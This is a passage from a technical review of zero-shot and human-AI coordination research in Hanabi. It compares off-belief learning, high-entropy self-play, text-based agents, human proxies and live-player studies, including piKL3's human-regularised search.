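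Averaging over the two bots avoids the labelling problem. Off-belief levels 3 and 4 both average 18.1, SyKLRBR 17.3, synchronous k-level 16.6, sequential k-level 13.6 and Other-Play 13.4. Off-belief level 1 has the lowest average, at 12.0. Fully grounded agents from different runs understand one another, but they miss the signals of a partner who relies on conventions. That partner probably also reads signals into their purely informative hints. Each bot is a single trained agent, so the standard errors don't cover how much the scores would change with another rank-based or colour-based partner.

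The advantage of off-belief learning over Other-Play was larger with three players. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents per method and formed each team from three different runs, a setup they found harder than pairing two copies of one agent with an agent from another run. Other-Play's score fell from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play, while level 4 of off-belief learning fell only from 23.38 to 23.02. Even level 1 scored 20.41 in cross-play, about three points more than Other-Play.

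### Self-play with a larger entropy bonus

In November 2025, Forkel and colleagues found that self-play with a large enough bonus for random choices does about as well as these specialised methods. The table below gives scores for every player count, with self-play before the slash and cross-play after it. The small bonus has a weight of 0.01, and the large one has a weight of 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. "Public memory" means the network design from off-belief learning.

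| Players | Small bonus | Large bonus | Large bonus, public memory | Off-belief learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.35 / 24.30 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.48 / 24.47 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 | – |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 | – |

With four or five players, agents from separate training runs score almost nothing together when the bonus is small, but a large bonus recovers nearly all of the loss. Forkel and colleagues trained their own version of off-belief learning only for two players (six levels) and three players (four levels), so the table doesn't show which method is better in larger teams.

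High-entropy self-play and off-belief learning score similarly where both are tested. With the same network design, high-entropy self-play leads by 0.16 points with two players and 0.08 with three. Without the public memory, it trails off-belief learning by 0.19 with three players. Each average comes from four runs. The new version of off-belief learning improves on the 2021 original by more than this, from 23.76 to 24.30 with two players and from 23.02 to 24.47 with three. Changes to the learning algorithm, the code and the number of levels therefore mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

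However, high-entropy self-play needs much less compute. A two-player run takes more than 40 hours on one GPU, compared with more than 240 hours for all six levels of off-belief learning.

### Why randomness removes arbitrary choices

Forkel and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small game. Two players each choose one of three options at the same time. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. They earn 1 if either chooses the third. Self-play settles on the first or second option at random, so agents from different runs average 0 when paired, although they would earn 1 every time by choosing the third.

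Write p1, p2 and p3 for the probabilities of the partner's choices. The three options are then worth:

- First: 2 × p1 − 2 × p2 + p3
- Second: −2 × p1 + 2 × p2 + p3
- Third: 1

If the partner has no preference between the first two options, each is worth only p3, and the third is better. But if the partner favours the first by a small amount d = p1 − p2, the first is worth 4d more than the second. The learner then favours it too, which gives the partner a reason to favour it more, and in this way an accidental preference becomes a convention.

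The bonus weakens this feedback. Forkel and colleagues show that when training comes to rest, the policy satisfies

π(a | τ) ∝ exp(Q(τ, a)/α)

where α is the weight on the bonus. In this game, a partner's lean of d produces a lean of about 4 × p1 × d/α in the learner. With α = 1.2, the players choose each of the first two options about 28% of the time, so the new lean is about 0.93d, and any accidental preference dies out. With α = 1, it is about 1.08d, and the preference grows. In their experiments, Forkel and colleagues also found that the runs stop disagreeing somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

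At α = 1.2, a trained player chooses the third option only 44% of the time. But when agents always take their most probable action after training, the agents from every run choose the third option, so every pair earns 1.

The right weight varies greatly from game to game. It was about 0.05 in two-player Hanabi and about 8 in a version of the cat-and-dog game in which revealing the animal loses 3 points. Cross-play also depends on λ, which controls how much the learning algorithm judges an action by the rewards that followed and how much by a learned estimate of future reward. With a weight of 0.05 in two-player Hanabi, cross-play was 24.48 at λ = 0.9, 16.18 at 0.8 and 7.94 at 0.5. Self-play stayed above 24.4 in all three cases, so a designer who looked only at self-play would have no reason to prefer 0.9. Forkel and colleagues suggest that cross-play falls because a lower λ makes the algorithm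 rely more on the learned estimate, whose errors can favour one of several equivalent options.

Their figures also show how unreliable an average of four runs can be. For a weight of 0.01 and λ = 0.9, the main results give a cross-play score of 15.45 and an appendix gives 22.78, although the listed settings are the same.

### An agent that reads the game as text

In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) changed how the agent represents the game instead of changing the training objective. Their agent, R3D2, learns by ordinary self-play. It receives a written description of the position and a short phrase for each legal action. A small language model, TinyBERT, encodes both, and the rest of the network uses the encodings to estimate the action's value. Because the network evaluates actions one by one, the same agent can play in games with two to five players.

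In two-player games, R3D2 agents from different runs scored about as well together as each did with a copy of itself. Sudhakar and colleagues believe that text input helps because exchanging two colours changes only a few words, so the agent can treat the two positions alike. Text input doesn't fully explain the result, since a version with text input but a fixed list of outputs, one per action, did better in cross-play than the ordinary agent but worse than R3D2. With three to five players, R3D2's self-play and cross-play scores both stayed above 15, while agents trained with ordinary self-play or Other-Play scored well with copies of themselves but poorly in cross-play.

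The test used three runs per method and 1,000 games per team, so it is less precise than the others. R3D2's runs also all start from the same pretrained TinyBERT weights. In the stricter version of zero-shot coordination that Treutlein and colleagues proposed, designers may not share parameters. Sudhakar and colleagues compared pretrained weights with random ones, but they report the effect on learning speed, not on cross-play, so it is unclear how well R3D2 agents would coordinate if their designers had started from different language models.

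### What grounding still offers

If simpler training methods do as well as off-belief learning in cross-play, the case for it depends on its control over how much agents infer, the uniqueness of its result, and how well its agents play with other kinds of partners.

The argument about control is the strongest. With off-belief learning, a designer can choose how many steps of inference agents make by setting the level, and the convention gap that Fukushima and colleagues measured rises with every level. High-entropy agents score about 24.5 in two-player Hanabi, compared with 20.9 for off-belief level 1, so they almost certainly read more into hints than their literal content. But the designer can't set how many steps of inference they make, because the weight on the entropy bonus only controls how random they are during training. Level 1 is also a useful reference point, because its score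 is an estimate of what a Hanabi team can achieve with almost no conventions.

The uniqueness argument is stronger in theory than in practice. The high-entropy training formula resembles the off-belief rule, with α in place of the temperature T. But its Q-values use beliefs derived from the policy still being learned rather than from a fixed one, so a unique solution is guaranteed only when α is large enough.

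This difference matters when a good plan requires a reliable partner, as in the version of the cat-and-dog game where revealing the animal lowers the score by 8 points. High-entropy training scores only 1 point in this version because Bob is too random. Under the off-belief rule with a low temperature, Alice can count on Bob to name an animal he has seen, so she reveals the animal and the team scores 2 points.

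But off-belief learning also fails in some games where high-entropy training fails. Suppose two players earn 3 for matching on either of two options, 2 for matching on a third, and nothing otherwise. Forkel and colleagues show that high-entropy agents choose at random between the first two and average 1.5. Off-belief agents do the same, as in the lever game, although the players could have earned 2 by both choosing the third. Separate runs also may not find the same solution, even when it is unique in theory. In Yokai, off-belief agents still did much worse with agents from other runs than with agents from their own.

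Evidence about play with other partners is incomplete. Forkel and colleagues tested their Hanabi agents only with one another, and the results for Other-Play show why we shouldn't assume that such agents will play well with others. Sudhakar and colleagues paired agents trained by different methods and found that level-4 off-belief agents scored better with R3D2 than with ordinary self-play or Other-Play agents. However, R3D2 scored better with those last two kinds of partner than the off-belief agents did, so grounding isn't the only way to make agents flexible.

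Language models often fail as partners where a grounded agent would succeed. Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position in the original cat-and-dog game to estimate its policy. Several models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which gave their partner no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always revealed the animal. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 revealed it more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

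Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same short statement of general principles for coordinating with strangers. With this statement, the models consistently revealed the animal and earned the guaranteed 5 points. So the grounded solution can be useful to agents that were never trained with off-belief learning, if something leads both players to look for it.

### Does agreement between seeds survive a change of code?

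Cross-play between seeds stands in for a harder test, in which separate teams write their own programs from the same description. It may be a poor substitute, because λ affects high-entropy agents and two designers could easily choose different values for it. Wolski and colleagues, in their check of Other-Play in Yokai published in August 2026, began with three network designs and two weights on the entropy bonus. They then varied details that a description of the method might leave open, such as λ, the discount factor, the number of layers, the weight initialization and whether the learning rate falls over time. They trained the resulting 22 implementations with eight seeds each, giving 176 agents. They dropped the 11 implementations whose agents averaged less than 5 points in self-play, because incompetent agents would score badly with any partner.

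Among the remaining 11, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points in cross-play (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the implementation therefore made no detectable difference beyond that of changing the seed.

The result is reassuring, but the experiment would not detect a small effect. The intervals allow a true difference of about 0.3 points, or 6% of the score, while the best methods in Hanabi differ by less than 1%. All 22 implementations also came from one team, which chose the variations and worked from a single understanding of the method. Separate teams might interpret the description differently.

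Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. If every agent plays every other, 18 of the 28 pairings include at least one of those three. Treating those 18 results as independent would make the implementation look reliably poor when only three runs were bad. To estimate the errors, they therefore used each agent in only one pairing per implementation.

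Off-belief learning has not yet had such a test, although its unique solution should in principle make it robust. Researchers could now run one in Hanabi by pairing the original agents with those from Forkel and colleagues' version. Forkel and colleagues compare the scores of the two sets of agents but report no games between the sets.

Even perfect agreement between runs can come from a shared bias. In Hayler and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, though its reasoning in one game included the observation that nothing made this code better than the opposite one. Copies of Gemini would do well in a test that paired them only with each other, but the same code failed with GPT-5.2.

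## Results with human partners and human proxies

Agents from separate training runs can play well together and still confuse people. Having people play with the agents tests this directly, but such experiments are slow and hard to repeat, so most researchers use human proxies. In the most thorough test with proxies, off-belief agents trained without human data came within two points of the score that the proxies reach with copies of themselves. There is less evidence from live players, and some of it shows that people can dislike a partner they score well with.

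### How Clone Bot learned to play

Hu and colleagues trained Clone Bot by supervised learning on game records from Board Game Arena. A network receives what one player saw and did in a recorded game and predicts that player's move on every turn. In tests, the bot makes the move with the highest predicted probability.

At each training step, the program also shuffled the five colours at random, as in Other-Play, to get more out of a limited number of games. This raised the bot's self-play score from 19.9 to 21.0 with two players, and from 13.1 to 17.5 with three players, for which Hu and colleagues had only 113,900 games.

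An agent trained purely by imitation has no experience of positions that people rarely get into. In the off-team experiments, Clone Bot made most of the fatal plays when it and an off-belief agent ran out of lives. A low score with Clone Bot may therefore mean that the off-belief agent's hints were misleading, or that the game reached a position where Clone Bot plays badly but a person would have coped.

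### Scores with Clone Bot in 2021

Two papers from 2021 report average scores with Clone Bot in two-player games:

| Method | Hu and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 8.55 ± 0.48 | 8.55 ± 0.48 |
| Sequential k-level, level 5 | 13.03 ± 1.91 | 13.03 ± 1.91 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 5 | – | 14.59 ± 0.25 |
| Synchronous k-level, level 5 | – | 15.86 ± 0.23 |
| SyKLRBR | – | 16.59 ± 0.16 |
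| Off-belief level 1 | 13.56 ± 0.15 | – |
| Off-belief level 2 | 16.03 ± 0.14 | – |
| Off-belief level 3 | 16.54 ± 0.28 | – |
| Off-belief level 4 | 16.76 ± 0.16 | 16.00 ± 0.13 |

All of these agents score much lower with Clone Bot than Clone Bot does with a copy of itself, even the best of them by more than four points. Training on 3,200 of the bot's recorded games, as in the off-team experiments, raised their scores by only about half a point.

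Hu and colleagues argue that progress in zero-shot coordination carries over to human-like partners. This holds within the off-belief hierarchy, where scores with Clone Bot rise along with cross-play scores, but not across methods. Other-Play agents score higher in cross-play than off-belief level 1 and sequential k-level agents, but lower than both with Clone Bot, where level 1 leads them by five points.

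The largest gain within the hierarchy, about 2.5 points, comes at level 2, where agents begin to draw inferences from their partner's choices. This makes sense if people's hints usually convey more than their literal content, as the convention gap in human play suggests. Levels 3 and 4 together add only 0.7 points.

With three players, off-belief levels 1 to 4 scored 13.1, 14.1, 14.0 and 13.9, compared with 12.2 for Other-Play. The standard errors for the off-belief scores are nearly half a point, so these results don't show any benefit from going beyond level 2.

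### Which method did best?

Cui and colleagues claim that SyKLRBR achieves the best result with Clone Bot. In their table, it scores 0.6 points higher than off-belief level 4, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. But if level 4 scores 16.76, as Hu and colleagues report, SyKLRBR scores 0.2 points lower, which is well within the error.

The papers give different numbers of training games for Clone Bot, so a change of bot could explain why their level-4 scores differ. However, the scores for Other-Play and sequential k-level agents are identical in both papers, down to the standard errors, and two different bots would almost certainly have produced different scores. Either both papers used the same bot and one of the level-4 scores is wrong or out of date, or at least one paper combines scores from two bots.

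The 2022 paper on off-team learning gives a third figure, an average of 16.2 points for ordinary level-4 agents playing with Clone Bot. The safest reading is that SyKLRBR and the higher off-belief levels do about equally well with Clone Bot.

### Stronger proxies from hanab.live

For the 2025 Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built human proxies that are much less likely to collapse in unfamiliar positions. They started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live and trained two proxies for each number of players.

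Training has two stages. First, a network learns to imitate the recorded players, much as Clone Bot did. A copy of this network then improves through self-play with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Forkel and colleagues also used, while a penalty keeps it close to the original imitation. The loss that training minimises is

L = (1 − λ) × L_PPO + λ × KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP)

Here π_BC is the imitation, which stays fixed, and π_HP is the proxy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their action probabilities are, and is large when the proxy gives little probability to a move the imitation often makes. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between scoring well and playing like the people in the data. When Dizdarević and colleagues removed the penalty, self-play produced agents that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

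The second stage mainly prevents games that score zero. The two-player imitations scored zero in 11% and 18% of their self-play games, while the finished proxies did so in at most 0.1%. Average scores rose by three to four points, to 22.6 and 23.0. With three players, the imitations scored zero in about 71% of games, and the second stage added around 15 points to the average score.

### How closely the proxies resemble people

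Self-play can introduce private conventions even when it starts from human play, so Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies in three ways.

They first paired the proxies with the imitations, which follow human habits closely but play less reliably. These mixed teams usually did well. Some three-player teams had average scores much lower than their medians, because a number of their games ended in zero while most of the others went well.

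Next, they tested how well the proxies predict human moves in games left out of training. The two-player proxies' most probable move matched the person's move 63% of the time, and the person's move was among their top four 95% of the time. The second stage of training had lowered the first figure by three percentage points for one proxy and eight for the other, so the proxies became stronger partly by playing somewhat less like people.

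In the two-player human games, players on average knew 44% of the colours and ranks of the cards they played, and gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token available. The proxies' averages were within two percentage points of both figures.

The last comparison is the weakest of the three, because agents can know similar amounts, on average, about the cards they play and still mean different things by their hints. Hu and colleagues found that off-belief level 4 was the closest of their off-belief agents to Clone Bot on this measure, yet the two average less than 17 points together. Predicting held-out moves is a stricter test, but a proxy that does well on it could still miss a convention that comes up in only a few percent of turns.

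All three checks also use data from one community, the hanab.live players whose taught conventions Fukushima and Puphal studied. Every game in the collection follows these conventions, known as the H-Group conventions. The 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.4 points, and none scored below 13. If these games are typical of the whole collection, the proxies represent skilled players who share a system, and may not reflect how beginners or families play. Dizdarević and colleagues left games between people and the proxies to future work.

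### The hosted test

Researchers register an experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games, which their agent plays with the proxies over the internet. They can train on the released games but can't download the proxies or practise with them, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the test. An optional second part measures how well the agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

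These were the first two-player results, published in June 2025:

| Agent | Human games used in training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation improved by self-play with a penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
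| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
| *For reference:* best response to an imitation of all the data | 101,096 | 22.59 | 23 |
| *For reference:* proxies with copies of themselves | 101,096 | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief level 4 agents score only 1.7 points less with the human proxies than with copies of themselves. They do this despite rarely using the finesse and similar conventions, perhaps because such plays are rare even in human games.

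Other-Play's median is five points above its mean, so it must fail badly in a substantial minority of games. For example, a team that scored 20 in seven games out of ten and zero in the rest would average 14. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains one agent as a best response to a varied population of self-play agents, has a similar mean. Dizdarević and colleagues trained it with 144 partners, four snapshots from each of 36 training runs, so a large variety of partners was not enough by itself for good coordination.

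Both Other-Play and off-belief level 4 score four to five points more with these proxies than with Clone Bot. The newer proxies rarely lose all their lives when they play with copies of themselves, and they may also be better at rescuing a game after a hint goes wrong. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the two agents suit hanab.live players better than Board Game Arena players.

The results also show that predicting people and cooperating with them are different skills. The imitation model trained on 1,858 games predicted human moves better than any other entry in the table, but it scored zero in at least half of its games, and off-belief level 4 scored ten times as many points. The imitation model's cross-entropy was 0.86, compared with 1.33 for level 4. If these figures use natural logarithms, the imitation model gave the person's actual move a probability of about 42% on a typical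 turn, and level 4 gave it about 26%.

Human data is much more useful when there is plenty of it. An agent trained as a best response to a model imitating the entire collection of human games averaged 22.6 points with the human proxies, 1.5 more than off-belief learning. However, its training partner was built from the same games as the proxies, so its training resembled the test.

The table has no error bars. Averaging over 1,000 games removes most of the luck in the deal, but several of the entries come from a single training run. None of the entries is a k-level agent. The challenge (AH2AC2) has a public leaderboard for later entries, so the ranking may have changed since June 2025.

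### Three players and language models

Off-belief learning is missing from the three-player results because Dizdarević and colleagues used agents that other researchers had already trained, and they had no access to three-player ones. Hu and colleagues had trained such agents in 2021, so the method does not rule out a three-player entry.

Without off-belief learning, the highest three-player scores among the entries came from a language model, DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 14.6 points when its prompt described the H-Group conventions and 14.4 when it didn't. An imitation agent improved by self-play averaged 14.0, and the proxies averaged 20.9 with copies of themselves. In two-player games, the description raised the language model's score from 5.4 to 9.9, less than half of what off-belief learning achieved. The language model played only 100 games per test because of the cost, so its narrow lead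 with three players could easily be due to chance.

These scores come from an early 2025 model and are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests models in games with two to five players, using several kinds of prompt, and also trains models on Hanabi data. It compares the models' scores with those from a large collection of human games. This helps show how skilled the models are, but a model could match human scores and still be a difficult partner for a person, as ordinary self-play agents are.

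### Early tests with live players

Rule-based programs provided the first evidence from live players. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists two earlier programs that averaged about 15 points with people. Both apply maxims about cooperative conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, such as giving as much information as the listener needs. According to Fukushima and colleagues, 41% of the people who played with one of these programs in a 2019 study took it for a human, compared with 24% for a simpler program.

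Other-Play averaged 15.8 points with people in its original 2020 test, a clear advantage over a self-play agent, which averaged 9.2. Each person played only one game with each agent, and the experiment used only two orderings of the deck. The 15.8 isn't comparable to Other-Play's 8.6 with Clone Bot, because only the test with people let teams keep their points after losing all three lives.

### Similar scores, different preferences

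In their own experiment, Siu and colleagues compared the same type of Other-Play agent with SmartBot, the rule-based program that assumes its partner follows the same rules it does. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because its designers had trained it to play with unfamiliar partners.

Twenty-nine adults played three games with each of two agents. They didn't know which was which, and the order varied between participants. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end on questions such as which they trusted more and which understood them better.

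Scores with the two agents didn't differ significantly. But the experiment was too small to show that they were equal, because some people's totals with the two agents were dozens of points apart. People clearly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including overall preference, trust and reliability. They were split only on which agent demanded more mental effort, and some comments suggested that Other-Play felt easy because the player had given up on working with it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

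Some participants preferred SmartBot even though they scored higher with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

Novices rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally, but the 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. SmartBot follows fixed rules that an experienced player can probably work out. People may care more about understanding a partner's conventions than about whether the partner uses any.

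People's ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28), and their ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with it. This is a problem for any evaluation that relies on scores alone. A human proxy can't report that it distrusts its partner, and it won't stop giving hints out of frustration. If people stop cooperating with an agent they dislike, its score with a proxy could overstate how useful it will be.

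Proxies may also understate how well people do over time. In the statistical analysis, scores rose by about five points from the first set of three games to the second, probably because people were learning. The proxies in the hosted challenge can respond to earlier events in a game, but their networks don't change between games. Their 1,000 games therefore measure how well an agent plays with partners who are new to it, and leave out any improvement that would come from people getting used to it.

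### Off-belief agents with people

The 2021 experiment didn't include off-belief learning, and it isn't obvious how people would have reacted to it. Level 1 ignores whatever a hint implies beyond its literal content, so people could have made the same complaint about wasted information.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, in which 241 people played Hanabi with a range of agents, including off-belief agents at levels 1, 2 and 4. The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. They also scored higher with people than Other-Play did, as they had with both kinds of proxy.

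The researchers had first measured each agent without people, to see which measurements would predict the ratings. The score people achieved with an agent only weakly predicted how much they liked it. How well the agent played with other AI agents was a better predictor. This is a reason to keep testing different kinds of agents with each other, even though cross-play within a single method can be as misleading as it was for Other-Play.

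Researchers are also developing better ways to measure what people think of a partner. In one study for *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by playing with the rule-based one. The games between people provide a baseline, since people don't always enjoy playing with one another either. Neither agent used off-belief learning or k-level training.

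No one appears to have published a test of k-level or SyKLRBR agents with live players. The evidence that these agents work well with people comes only from tests with Clone Bot.

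## Building human data into the reasoning

Starting from random play keeps private codes out of training, but it also leaves out conventions that people already share, such as the finesse. People use these conventions from the start of a game. Fukushima and Puphal measured a convention gap in the first five turns of 18.3 percentage points for people and 6.8 for off-belief level 5. In the off-belief learning paper, Hu and colleagues say their method also doesn't capture how people try to discard in ways their partner can predict, or how they adapt to each other during a game.

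Researchers can supply some of this by training on records of human play. They usually begin with a policy that imitates people, again written π_BC. It can serve as the base policy or level 0 of a hierarchy, as an agent's training partner, or as an anchor that keeps the agent's play close to human habits.

### Human play as the base policy

An invented version of the pet game shows how a human base policy would change the result. Suppose that people in some community turn the light on for a cat and leave it off for a dog 90% of the time, and do the reverse the other 10%. If the base policy copies these people, Bob believes with probability 0.9 that the pet is a cat when he sees the light on. His expected score from guessing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so he guesses. Alice expects this and always signals with the light in the more common way, so the team scores 10, compared with 5 under a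 random base policy.

Now suppose people follow the code only 55% of the time. Bob expects 1 point from guessing, still more than the 0.5 he would get by ending the game, so the trained agents again use the light and score 10 together. But a person who reads the light correctly only 55% of the time would average 1 point with this Alice. An agent trained as a best response to such people would show them the pet and score 5, provided they name what they see. Off-belief learning can turn a weak human habit into a firm rule because it trains agents for partners who will follow the new policy from now on, while a best response is trained for partners who keep playing like people.

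The theory of off-belief learning allows a base policy, π_BC, that imitates human play. The result is still unique if π_BC gives every legal action some probability. The improvement guarantee also becomes more useful, because the new team must score about as well as the imitation rather than random players. The agent's beliefs would be roughly right when its partner is a person. They could account for the finesse if the imitation had learned it, though the clone that Fukushima and Puphal trained on 1,700 games had not.

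No one seems to have published an attempt to run off-belief learning this way. The closest is the off-team experiment by Cui and colleagues, who trained on recorded games played by a model that imitates people, but still interpreted every past action as off-belief level 3 play.

### Imitated people as training partners

A more common approach is to freeze the imitation and train an agent to score as highly as possible with it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) describes an influential early test in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen layout and split them in half. They trained one imitation on each half, then used one as the agent's training partner and the other as the human proxy for testing. This way, the agent wasn't tested with the same network it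 had trained with.

The imitations sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. An agent trained as a best response to a faulty imitation can learn to work around or exploit faults that people don't have.

Results from the hosted Hanabi challenge suggest that best responses can move far from human play. Dizdarević and colleagues measured how well agents predicted people's moves, using cross-entropy, where lower is better. The imitation agent trained on 1,858 games scored 0.86, while the best response to it scored 10.82. Even a best response to an imitation agent trained on all 101,096 games scored 5.00. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes, so part of the difference may come from how decisive these agents are.

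### Staying close to human play

One remedy is a penalty for leaving human habits, similar to the one used to train the challenge's human proxies. At each history τ, the agent chooses its action probabilities π to maximise

Σ over a of π(a | τ) × Q(τ, a) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_BC)

The first term is the expected future reward, and the second is the penalty. The solution is

π(a | τ) ∝ π_BC(a | τ) × exp(Q(τ, a)/λ)

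With a small λ, the agent takes the action with the highest value and ignores what people would do, while with a large λ it copies people even when another move is better. If the imitation policy were uniformly random, this formula would be the softmax from the off-belief rule, with λ as the temperature.

Suppose that in some position people give a hint 80% of the time and play a card 20% of the time, but playing is worth one point more than hinting. The agent plays the card 29% of the time with λ = 2, 65% of the time with λ = 0.5, and almost always with λ = 0.1. A greedy version picks the action with the highest Q(τ, a) + λ log π_BC(a | τ), so here it would play the card whenever playing was worth at least 1.39λ points more than hinting.

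Jacob and colleagues introduced this rule in 2022 as part of a search method called piKL. They found that some values of λ make play much stronger without reducing how accurately the method predicts human moves. Lowering λ further raises the score but makes the predictions less accurate.

### The three steps of piKL3

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, use this penalty at three points in building piKL3, a Hanabi agent. They began with about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena, without removing weak ones. The games used for training averaged 15.9 points. A model trained to imitate the players in those games predicted 63.6% of people's moves in unseen games and averaged 19.7 points when playing with a copy of itself.

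The first step improves this imitation by having two copies play together, each searching before it moves. A belief model generates hands the player might hold, and the program simulates 10,000 continuations, divided evenly among the legal actions, to estimate each action's value. The player then chooses by the piKL rule, with the original imitation as the anchor. The program draws λ at random for each player, from ranges centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, to represent people of different skill.

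Each player searches on the false assumption that the partner isn't searching. Hu and colleagues accept this error because both players stay close to the same human policy, so their beliefs remain roughly right. They generated 250,000 games this way, which took 500 GPUs 42 hours, and trained a new imitation policy on them. This policy takes the skill setting λ as an input, and its average score ranges from 21.8 points at λ = 10 to 22.7 at λ = 1.

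The second step trains a best response to the improved imitation, whose skill setting changes from game to game. Its Q-learning targets are calculated as if the agent's next move maximizes Q + λ log π_BC rather than Q alone. With λ = 0.1, human habits mainly affect the choice between moves of similar value. The resulting agent averages 23.0 to 23.3 points with its training partner.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues also trained an ordinary best response to the original imitation, without a penalty. It averages 23.2 points when paired with the imitation, which scores only 19.7 with a copy of itself. They suspect the agent scores this high partly by exploiting the imitation's flaws.

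The third step adds search while the agent plays with people, to guard against bad moves in unfamiliar positions. Simulating a few moves ahead often reveals a disastrous choice, such as a play that loses the last life. The search simulates 5,000 continuations per move, using the improved imitation as its model of the partner. It is anchored to the agent from the second step with λ = 2, so it usually departs from that agent's choice only when another move looks much better.

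### Play with a diverse group

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Board Game Arena, social media and Discord groups. Each tester played with piKL3, with the ordinary best response and with a human expert, in random order. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players couldn't chat and had random usernames, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were AI.

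The testers rated their own skill. Their average scores, with standard errors, were:

| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
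| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents did better than the human experts, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. If we treat the games as independent, piKL3's overall lead of 2.6 points is about 1.4 times its standard error. The lead is clearer among the 42 testers who weren't experts. They averaged 11.7 points with the human experts and 16.5 with piKL3, a difference of about twice its standard error.

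Expert testers did best with other experts. Hu and colleagues suggest that these players follow a few well-known sets of conventions and recognise them quickly. The agents learned from games on Board Game Arena, while many experts play on other sites. Conventions may also explain experts' low scores with beginners, since those that work within the experts' community can confuse people outside it. Many advanced players also rarely play the two-player game with strangers.

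The experiment doesn't show that piKL3 is better than the simpler agent. Their overall scores differ by less than half a point, and the simpler agent scored slightly higher with beginners and intermediate players.

### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3's advantage to be larger with strong players, so they ran a second experiment with experts only. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, and knew which one they were playing with. The researchers paid the experts $0.60 per point.

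The experts averaged 22.23 ± 0.52 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 ± 0.59 over 111 games with the ordinary best response. They reached the maximum of 25 points in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the best response. Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games, and call both results strongly suggestive. These values match one-sided tests, which check only whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests on the same figures would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The same experts played many of the games, so the scores aren't fully independent.

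The results favour piKL3 but could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues couldn't afford to test its three steps separately, so we don't know which of them helped. They left out off-belief agents because they thought it unfair to compare methods that use human data with methods that don't. This leaves no direct comparison of piKL3 and off-belief learning with live players.

### People who reason about the agent

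A frozen imitation responds to the situations an agent creates, but nothing in it explicitly represents what people think the agent is trying to do. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, added this with a level-k model. Their level 0 is an imitation of how people move towards a given goal. A level-1 person watches the agent and works out its goal g by assuming that it moves like level 0:

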